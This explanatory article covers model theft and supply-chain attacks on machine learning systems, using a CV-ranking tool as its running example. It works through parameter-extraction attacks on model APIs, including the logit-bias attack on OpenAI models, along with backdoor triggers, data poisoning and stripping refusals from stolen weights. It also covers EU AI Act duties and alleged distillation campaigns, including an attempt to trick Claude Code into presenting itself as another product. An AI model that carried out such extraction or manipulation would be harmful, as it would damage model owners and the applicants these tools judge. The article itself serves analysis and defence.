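# Model theft and supply-chain attacks on deployed machine learning systems, and the cybersecurity duties that cover them

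## What can be stolen from or planted in a deployed machine learning system

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. In model theft, someone copies the model inside the system, or its capabilities, without permission. In a supply-chain attack, someone reaches the system through software, data, a ready-made model or a hosted service that the system's maker got from a third party. Both attacks can affect a deployed system, meaning one that customers already use. Several recent laws, chief among them the European Union's AI Act of 2024, require someone to guard against at least some of these attacks. Which attacks the laws cover, and who must guard against them, depend a good deal on how the system's parts fit together.

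A tool that ranks job applicants has all the relevant parts. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance on the AI Act describes a typical one, which takes in CVs and other records, compares them with job descriptions or past hiring data, and gives recruiters a score for each candidate or a shortlist, such as the top five. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but they rely mainly on it. The Commission treats this tool as a high-risk AI system, a class that covers systems for uses the Act lists as risky, such as hiring or credit scoring, and safety parts of regulated products. A tool that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database is not subject to the strict rules for high-risk systems.

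### The parts of a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a small software company, the vendor, wants to build the ranking tool. It will probably download a language model from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets, rather than train one from scratch. It picks an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine what it does with any input. They are stored as files, and anyone with those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

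A model may already be compromised before the vendor downloads it. Its makers probably gathered much of their training text from the open web, where strangers can alter it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an attacker can exploit a dataset published as a list of web addresses by buying some of the listed domains and putting new content there. This is an example of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a finished model and offers it for others to build on. Either can leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In a tool that ranks CVs, the trigger might be an odd phrase that sends any CV containing it to the top of the list.

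Next the vendor fine-tunes the model, training it further on more specialised material, such as several years of job applications with a note of who got an interview. If some of those records come from clients or a data broker, an attacker could also tamper with the model through them. Fine-tuning on clean records does not reliably remove an earlier problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also produces a new set of weights, which are worth stealing because, unlike the downloaded ones, they belong to the vendor alone.

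The model relies on a lot of ordinary software. One code library extracts the text from PDF files, another runs the model on graphics chips, and both depend on further libraries that the vendor's programmers may never have looked at. Installation tools usually fetch these packages from public repositories without anyone reading them, so an attacker who gains control of one package can put code into the ranking tool with the next update. Serving software loads the weights into a server's memory so that it can answer requests. That server has to hold the weights in usable form, and it tends to hold passwords and access keys for other services too. An intruder who breaks into that server can copy the weight files, which is called weight theft.

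Customers see only an API, an interface through which their own recruitment software sends in a CV and a job description and receives a score. The weights stay on the server, but every answer carries a little information about them. A competitor who submits enough CVs and keeps the scores can train a model to produce much the same ones. Copying part of a model, or its function, by querying it is called model extraction. The competitor's technique, training one model on the outputs of another, is called distillation, and it is lawful and routine when the owner has agreed to it. An attacker can sometimes also work out some of the parameters from the answers. How much an attacker can learn depends heavily on what the API returns. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some interfaces return probabilities along with the answer and others do not. Similarly, a ranking tool that returned only "high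 fit" or "low fit" would reveal less to a copyist than one that returned a score out of a hundred.

Applicants can also attack the tool, for instance by hiding text in a CV to raise its score. They don't copy the model or plant anything in the system, so specialists class these attacks separately, as evasion and prompt injection.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, applies this scheme to machine learning. Confidentiality means that secrets stay with the people entitled to them. A rival who rebuilds the ranking tool's model from its scores breaches confidentiality. Integrity means that the system and its data are as they should be. Someone who slips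 doctored records into the hiring data, so that the tool favours graduates of one college, breaches integrity. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The report describes an attack on availability called the "sponge example", an input designed to make the model compute for as long as possible. Enough CVs of that sort, arriving together, could stall the service for every customer.

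Model theft in itself breaches only confidentiality. After a thief copies a hiring tool's weights, the tool still ranks the same applicants in the same order, and the vendor may have no sign of the theft. The loss is also hard to reverse, because a company cannot recall a copied file the way it can change a stolen password. Other damage may come later, because an attacker can use the copy to prepare an attack on the original, for example by privately testing thousands of doctored CVs until one works and submitting only that one. An attack made with full knowledge of the system is called "white-box". Vassilev and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes manage without a copy of the target, by developing a hostile input on an open-weight model and then using it against a closed one.

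Sources classify model theft differently. Vassilev and colleagues file model extraction under "privacy", explaining that researchers on machine learning attacks tend to use this word where the rest of the security world uses "confidentiality". Their taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity. It therefore includes model extraction but not copying the weights off a server, even though the latter produces a better copy. (Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has since drafted a new NIST edition on the same broad plan.) Bezombes and colleagues include "model disclosure" among their examples of confidentiality attacks, meaning a leak of the parameter values through human error or through a third party with weak security. These differences matter because Article 15(5) of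 the AI Act uses the term "confidentiality attacks" without defining it.

A supply-chain attack usually breaks integrity first, because the attacker has put something into the system that the vendor did not choose, even if the system then behaves perfectly for months. A model with a backdoor can give wrong rankings when its trigger appears, and if the attacker planted nothing else, the harm is limited to those rankings. A compromised code library can do more, because it typically runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it. It can read the weight files, the access keys and any CV passing through memory, and send them all to the attacker's machine. A model file can do the same if its format lets it carry executable code. When an attacker tampers with a component to steal data in this way, a single incident breaches both integrity and confidentiality.

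According to Vassilev and colleagues, scanning for known vulnerabilities, a routine precaution with ordinary software, helps with some of the risks in model files, but methods for finding behaviour planted in the weights are still only proposals. As a fallback, they suggest treating the model as untrusted and designing the application so that a bad output does limited harm. A dataset's publisher can issue a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, for downloaders to check. This catches a swap made after publication but not poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed the hash. Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that existing standards largely failed to address tracing data and AI components through their life cycles, although reused third-party and open-source parts were an obvious source of risk.

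### Who is harmed

When a competitor copies the ranking model, the vendor loses because it paid for data and training that now benefit someone else. Job applicants may notice nothing as long as the thief only wants to save money. They have more reason to worry if the thief uses the copy without the vendor's checks for bias, or without anyone to take complaints. The theft of a powerful general-purpose model is much more worrying. Its developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but Vassilev and colleagues describe how people who control a model's weights can remove refusals by further training, which would expose the public to a capable model without that safeguard.

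Tampering, such as planting a backdoor or poisoning a dataset, hurts the applicants whom the tool wrongly marks down and the employer who relies on it and hires worse people. The vendor also suffers, but later and indirectly, through complaints and lost customers.

This difference decides which laws apply. Trade secret and contract law protect the owner by letting the vendor pursue whoever copied its model, but they generally do not require the vendor to guard the model for anyone else's sake. The AI Act is meant to protect other people too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a European Union law that amends the Act, restates its aims, which include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as support for innovation and the single market. A hidden behaviour that shuts out qualified applicants is clearly the kind of harm such a law is meant to prevent.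 A theft that costs the vendor money but does not change the rankings fits those aims much less well, and one can argue that a safety law's cybersecurity duty does not cover it at all. For the most capable models, one can argue that the duty does cover theft, because the unguarded copy is itself the danger, and some legislators have written duties specifically for those models.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" has the same slant. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Silent copying of a weight file could qualify only as serious harm to property, and even that is doubtful.

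### How EU product law works

Like EU laws on products such as machinery and toys, the AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as any person or organization that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is any person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The vendor of the ranking tool is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. An employer that builds a tool for its own hiring is both. If the base model is general-purpose, the company that made it is also a provider, with duties that concern the model, and the vendor is a "downstream provider" because it integrates that model into a system. The volunteer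 who maintains the PDF library has neither role through that work, although an attack may well begin with the library.

The JRC, the Commission's research service, studied the original proposal in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023). The study treats a model as an essential component of a system but not a system on its own, and interprets the cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems as applying to the whole system. On that reading, the vendor is responsible for the complete ranking tool, including the downloaded parts.

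The AI Act sets general requirements for providers and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes how these are made. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC, whose committees of experts from industry, academia and elsewhere write the standard. The Commission then reviews it and, if it matches the law, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must presume that its system complies unless they can prove otherwise. Providers may comply in some other way, but then they have to show that they comply. Under Article 40, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the presumption holds only as far as the standard covers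 the requirement, so a cybersecurity standard that omitted model theft would give a provider no presumption on that point.

Most of the detail is still missing. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 the Act had only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft when the German standards body DIN (2026) opened it for public comment until 15 July 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry, it covers data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and confidentiality attacks. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems.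 The rules for hiring tools and the other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of hardware and software products, also relies on standards for its detail. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

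## Recovering a model's parameters by querying it

Anyone who can buy access to the CV-ranking tool can try to extract its model. Many attackers would settle for distilling a rough copy. In exact extraction, the attacker treats each answer as an equation whose unknowns are the weights, and solves for them. This method recovers all the weights of simple models, and it has recovered one layer of several commercial language models. By the end of 2026, researchers had also extracted whole neural networks, but only small ones, and with far more freedom than a customer of a commercial language model has.

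### Three queries for a simple model

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces research on model extraction back to 1991. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made extraction a practical worry. It examined services that trained models on customers' data, run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML. Some of these services let a model's owner charge other people for each prediction.

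Many of these models were logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. If w·x stands for the sum of the inputs times their weights, then p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), which rearranges to

ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b.

The attacker chose x and can work out the left-hand side from the answer, so only w and b are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. A model with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 queries are enough if no query repeats information from the others.

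Suppose the ranking tool were so crude that it counted only years of experience and spelling mistakes, and returned the probability that an applicant deserves an interview. The attacker sends in three invented CVs:

| CV | Years of experience | Spelling mistakes | Probability returned | ln(p/(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1.0 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.4502 | −0.2 |

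CV A has zeros for both inputs, so its score equals b, which is −1. CV B gives 5w₁ − 1 = 1, so each year of experience has a weight of 0.4. CV C gives 2 + 2w₂ − 1 = −0.2, so each spelling mistake has a weight of −0.6. The attacker can now calculate the tool's exact score for any CV for free.

Real models have more inputs, but not many more. Tramèr and colleagues copied a set of logistic regressions with an average of 41 queries each and a maximum of 113, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried. On Amazon's live service, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. They attacked only models that they had trained in their own accounts. Decision trees have no such equations, so the attack searches for the thresholds at which the answer changes. It exactly reproduced a tree for credit decisions on BigML with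 1,150 queries. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy because its equations can't be solved directly. The researchers had to fit the weights numerically, and reached 99.96% agreement after 11,125 queries.

The number of queries needed to recover a model's parameters depends on the model's size, not on what its owner spent to train it. If a vendor paid for ten years of hiring records and fitted a logistic regression to them, recovering it would take no more queries than recovering a logistic regression of the same size fitted to free data.

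### The last layer of a language model

Most of a large language model's billions of weights affect its answer in ways that no linear equation describes. The final step is linear, however, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

Such a model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes a prompt through many layers to produce a hidden state g, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension and is typically a few thousand. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W to get a list of scores, or logits, z = Wg, with one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Every z is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, so although each z may contain 100,000 scores, all of them lie in a space of at most h dimensions, however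 many prompts the attacker tries.

For example, a toy model might have three tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The first and second tokens' scores are the first and second hidden numbers, respectively, and the third token's score is their sum. The hidden state (2, 1) produces the scores (2, 1, 3), and (0, 4) produces (0, 4, 4). Because the third score is always the sum of the other two, every possible set of scores lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. An outsider who notices the plane learns that the hidden dimension is two, and the tilt of the plane depends on W.

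With thousands of dimensions, the attacker finds the "plane" by singular value decomposition. They collect the scores for more than h prompts as the columns of a matrix Q and factor it as Q = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how much the scores vary along each. In perfect arithmetic, exactly h singular values would be above zero. Real models round their numbers, which makes the others tiny instead of zero, so the attacker counts the values before the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found that the number of substantial values stopped growing at 2,048, however many more prompts they sent. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the official 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

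The same calculation nearly recovers the layer itself. Q is W times a matrix of hidden states, so UΣ = WG for some unknown h-by-h matrix G, and the attacker has W up to a linear transformation. Further queries cannot remove the ambiguity entirely, because rotating all the hidden states inside the model and adjusting the weights to compensate would change W without changing the model's answers.

All this assumes that the attacker can see every token's score, which no commercial API showed. OpenAI's API did return the log-probabilities ("logprobs") of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to make a word less likely. An attacker could add a large bias B to four obscure tokens, pushing them into the top five alongside the token that ranked first without the bias. A logprob is a score minus a correction that is the same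 for every token in that answer. Subtracting the top-ranked token's logprob and B from an obscure token's logprob therefore cancels the correction and leaves the difference between the two original scores.

At four tokens per query, an attacker needs 25,000 queries to cover a vocabulary of 100,000 for a single prompt. Finding only the hidden dimension, h, takes fewer queries, since the attacker needs slightly more than h tokens and can ignore the rest. Carlini and colleagues also showed that the attack works with one logprob per answer, or even none. Without logprobs, the attacker adjusts the biases until one token just overtakes another, and the best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score.

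With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 (under 2 million queries) | $4 (under 20 million queries) |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 (under 4 million) | $12 (under 40 million) |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 (under 4 million) | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 (under 40 million) | $2,000 (estimate) |
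| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 (under 40 million) | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage.

OpenAI then stopped the logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, and Google also changed its API. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) independently discovered the same leak in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Two later papers differ on how much providers still reveal, but the 2024 attack fails under either description. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still gives access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural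 Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most providers return the logprob of each token the model produces but no longer accept a logit bias.

At best, the attack recovered only the model's last layer. In the smallest LLaMA model, which has about 7 billion weights, that layer would account for 32,000 × 4,096, or roughly 131 million, which is under 2% of the total and far too little to run the model. The attack works on the last layer because only the softmax is applied after it, and the attacker can undo the softmax. The outputs of earlier layers pass through attention, normalisation and other non-linear operations, so they don't follow a similar rule. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the last one. The attacker does learn the model's width, which is a clue to its overall size. Although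 little is stolen, the attack may still count as a "confidentiality attack" under the AI Act.

### Whole networks in the laboratory

Since 2020, cryptographers have been recovering every layer of much smaller networks, starting with networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the network's output bends where a unit's input crosses zero.

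The network f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 4) + 1 has a single unit. Its output stays at 1 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each step of 1. An attacker can look for this bend by computing f(x+δ) + f(x−δ) − 2f(x) for a small δ, which is zero wherever the output is straight. At x = 2, with δ = 0.1, the result is 0.6. From this the attacker learns where the unit switches and that its two weights multiply to 6. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 3 and 2, but the network behaves the same either way. If the network has many inputs, the attacker repeats the test in different directions, and the sizes of the bends give the ratios between the unit's weights. A separate step determines on which side of the bend the unit is active. After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and start on the next layer.

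Small errors in recovering one layer spoil the recovery of later layers. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that the existing approach broke down beyond the third hidden layer and fixed it well enough to extract deeper networks, though rounding errors remained the main limit. Liu and colleagues dropped another assumption, that the attacker knows the network's design, and recovered both the design and the weights of convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

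Language models are transformers, which mostly use smooth functions without sharp bends. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers one component by using the output's gradual curvature instead. In the most complete result so far, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) extracted an entire transformer block with just over a million parameters. Language models stack dozens of these blocks. The extraction took less than half a query per parameter, which was possible because each query returned 256 numbers. Even when the block ran in BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%.

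However, the block was synthetic, and the attackers knew its design, could feed it any numbers, and saw its raw output. A language model's customer can choose only tokens from a fixed list and sees only the output of the whole model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) used trained weights from the open-weight model Qwen3-0.6B, but again with one component isolated from the rest of the model. Zheng and colleagues mention an attack on several layers together, which so far works on small synthetic models at very high numerical precision. None of these attacks starts from the access a paying customer has. Still, the field is moving quickly, and Zheng and colleagues disclose a substantial AI contribution to their paper, so the pace of progress since 2020 may be a poor guide to the next few years.

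### When the answer is only a label

An obvious precaution is to return only labels, which makes the attack take more queries but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the two-input ranking tool returned only "interview" or "reject", with the cutoff at a probability of 0.5. The attacker keeps the spelling mistakes at zero and varies the experience, and the label flips at 2.5 years. With two mistakes, it flips at 5.5 years. At each flip w·x + b = 0, so 2.5w₁ + b = 0 and 5.5w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0. Solving these gives w₂ = −1.5w₁ and b = −2.5w₁. These are the correct proportions (0.4, −0.6 and −1), and the missing overall scale doesn't affect any label. Finding each flip to a hundredth of a year, within a range of ten years, takes about ten queries, so the whole attack needs about twenty instead of three. Tramèr and colleagues found that a similar attack on real two-class models needed about 50 times as many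 queries as solving equations from probabilities.

Label-only attacks also work on deep networks, if the networks are small enough. The boundary between two labels bends where a hidden unit switches on or off, and the attacker uses those bends to recover the parameters. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, report the first fully black-box extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each and classified small pictures of digits or clothes. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise rather than pictures.

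Scaling this up may be difficult. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points to hidden units that are almost always on. A single such unit can block the attack, and finding inputs where it switches gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Some larger demonstrations also have caveats. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), part of the running time for one network is an estimate that relies on access to the target's internals, which a real attacker would not have.

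A language model that returns only the token it picks is like a classifier that returns only a label. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied an interface that accepts a logit bias and returns tokens without probabilities. Earlier attacks of this type found only the differences between tokens' scores. Chen and Gong recovered the scores themselves by choosing biases so that the computer's rounding determined which token the model picked. Using only the returned tokens, they extracted the last layer of a small model, again up to a linear transformation.

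Restricting the API seems to have worked, since an attacker without a logit bias learns much less for much more money. NightVision, an attack by Ellis and colleagues, needs one logprob per generated token. It repeats odd prompts until the same tokens have appeared for each, then examines the singular values much as Carlini and colleagues did. Across 32 open-weight models, its estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. By also timing the responses, it estimated the number of layers and parameters, with errors of around 53% for models above 3 billion parameters. For models with billions of parameters, it needs more than 200 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000 for a rough estimate of the hidden dimension, compared with $1 to find it exactly for ada.

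### What the defences cost honest users

This success harmed the customers who used those features. Some developers used the logit bias to keep a model's output to a required format or to steer its style. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve part of that use. Alternatively, providers could allow either the bias or logprobs but not both in one query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Customers also lose a way to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the leaked information lets outsiders identify a model and notice when the provider has changed it, and they thought these benefits outweighed the harm to providers. If the CV-ranking tool returned only "interview" or "reject", recruiters who might want to overrule it could not see which candidates had narrowly missed.

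Rounding inconveniences users much less, but it also protects the model less. If the two-input tool had rounded its three probabilities to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.45, the attacker would have calculated weights of 0.398 and −0.598 and a constant of −0.995, close to the true 0.4, −0.6 and −1. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop their attack on logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one using only labels. Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of an open-weight model in 8 bits and then 4 bits instead of 16, and found the hidden dimension just as easily. Lower precision hinders attacks on deeper layers more. When the Qwen3 component returned its answers in BF16 instead of a 32-bit format, the typical error of the copy rose from 0.8% to 8%. A provider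 can also add random noise to the scores. Enough noise would stop the attack on the last layer but make the answers worse for everyone.

A rate limit cannot protect a small model, because a recruiter could send 41 queries in an ordinary morning. It could hinder an attack on a language model. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of biased queries for any one prompt, but the provider would have to store every customer's queries and compare them across customers, because an attacker can open many accounts. This would create a privacy risk for all customers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a defence based on proof of work, in which the customer's computer must do an otherwise useless calculation to get answers. This would use up honest users' time and electricity. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of queries would inconvenience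 them less, but attackers have often evaded it.

Other defences alter the model. Splitting the last layer in two, with a non-linear step between, would remove the regularity that Carlini and colleagues exploited, but every answer would take much more computation. Adding fake dimensions takes less computation and misleads an attacker about the model's size, with no noticeable effect on its predictions. It made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. TraintoDefend, the first defence designed specifically against the cryptographers' attacks, makes the weights of different units resemble each other, so that the attacker cannot easily tell which bend belongs to which unit. Its designers reported that existing attacks had not succeeded after 48 hours. In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeated it with a better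 way of sorting the bends. Chen and Gong's remedy for their own attack adds almost no computation. The provider subtracts the highest score from all the others before adding the customer's bias, which left the model's choice of tokens unchanged in their tests. This hides the absolute level of the scores but still leaks the differences between them.

A watermark does not prevent extraction, but it may help the owner prove it afterwards. For example, the owner might train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then try those inputs on a suspected copy. An honest user who happened to enter one of them would get a wrong answer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* describes a mark that does not affect users' answers because it is already present in the model's outputs. A model's logprobs lie on a high-dimensional ellipse specific to that model. However,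 a thief can erase the mark by modifying the copy, and checking for it requires logprobs, which most providers no longer give out.

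## The distillation campaigns against US language models, 2024 to 2026

No published attack recovers all the weights of a commercial language model through its API. A competitor may not need the weights, because distillation can use the model's ordinary answers to produce a model that behaves like the original, which can be worth nearly as much. US developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an enormous scale since at least late 2024, and three US security agencies joined the accusation in September 2026. China's government rejects it.

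### How a student learns from a teacher

In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". The distiller usually starts with a student that has a general command of language but lacks a particular skill, such as fixing software bugs. The distiller writes thousands of prompts that exercise this skill, sends them to the teacher and keeps the good answers. If it can, it also collects the teacher's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer.

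Then it fine-tunes the student on what it has collected, one token at a time. Suppose the next word in the teacher's answer is "sort", and the student gave that word a probability of 0.2. The student's error on that token, called the loss, is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training shifts each of the student's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When the probability reaches 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. After millions of tokens, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for prompts it wasn't trained on.

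This calculation doesn't use the teacher's weights. The student can have a different design and size, and it ends up with different weights that produce similar text. A distiller gets only the skills that its prompts covered, whereas attacks that solve for the weights would give the same result whatever the attacker wanted the model for.

The teacher model can also provide the scores used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes accounts that sent Claude a marking scheme along with answers to grade.

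### What the student gains, and what happens to the safeguards

Reasoning is especially valuable to a distiller because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Anthropic tested this by distilling its own Claude Opus 4.8, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found that exact reasoning produced better students than summaries did. These experiments explain why developers hide the raw reasoning, but they don't measure how much of a student's ability comes from its teacher overall, because they only compare distilled students with each other.

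The evidence that distillation removes safeguards is weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic said distilled models were "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as developing biological weapons, but it reported no tests of this. The claim is plausible, since some safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, and these stay on the provider's servers. A student model could learn to refuse dangerous requests if it were trained on the teacher's refusals, but a distiller looking for programming skill has little reason to collect them.

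By October, Anthropic was reporting in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that developers had already released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. Its example was Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, which it accused of distilling the hacking skills of US models. Even if Anthropic is right, this shows only that those developers added weak safeguards. A developer could train an equally capable model without distillation and release it just as unprotected. Distillation matters to public safety mainly because it may let developers with weak safeguards reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

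### Anthropic's account of 16 million exchanges

Three US developers made accusations in February 2026. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Anthropic's report, published on 23 February, gave the most detail. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three laboratories:

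| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers; accounts shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools or operate a computer | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
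| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the traffic.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers. The resellers run large networks of fake accounts on Anthropic's API and on the cloud companies that offer Claude, and replace any account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* records that Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026.

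Anthropic has published its totals, a description of the kinds of evidence it used, and one approximate example of a prompt, but not the logs, account names or network addresses. SCSP, a US think tank that treats distillation as a serious threat, labels the figures a provider's allegations, not independently verified counts. It also cautions that a reseller's customer is not necessarily a distiller. An exchange that a laboratory collected may also never have been used to train a model.

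The case against MiniMax is probably the best documented, because Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models, but rarely in such a coordinated way.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US government added its own accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that distillation was the "critical core" of the six companies' development.

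According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one service and can hide who is sending the requests. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that get around the bans on customers in China. Premium subscriptions, bought in bulk and shared among teams of programmers, kept the cost down. Software switched requests to another route when a provider blocked one, and tested the answers for signs that the provider had started to tamper with them. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

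The advisory is unusually specific about which company copied which model, but the details do not always fit together. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek released the first R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models was available. The agencies may mean DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but they do not explain this. Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, an odd example of a restricted capability because it is an open-weight model.

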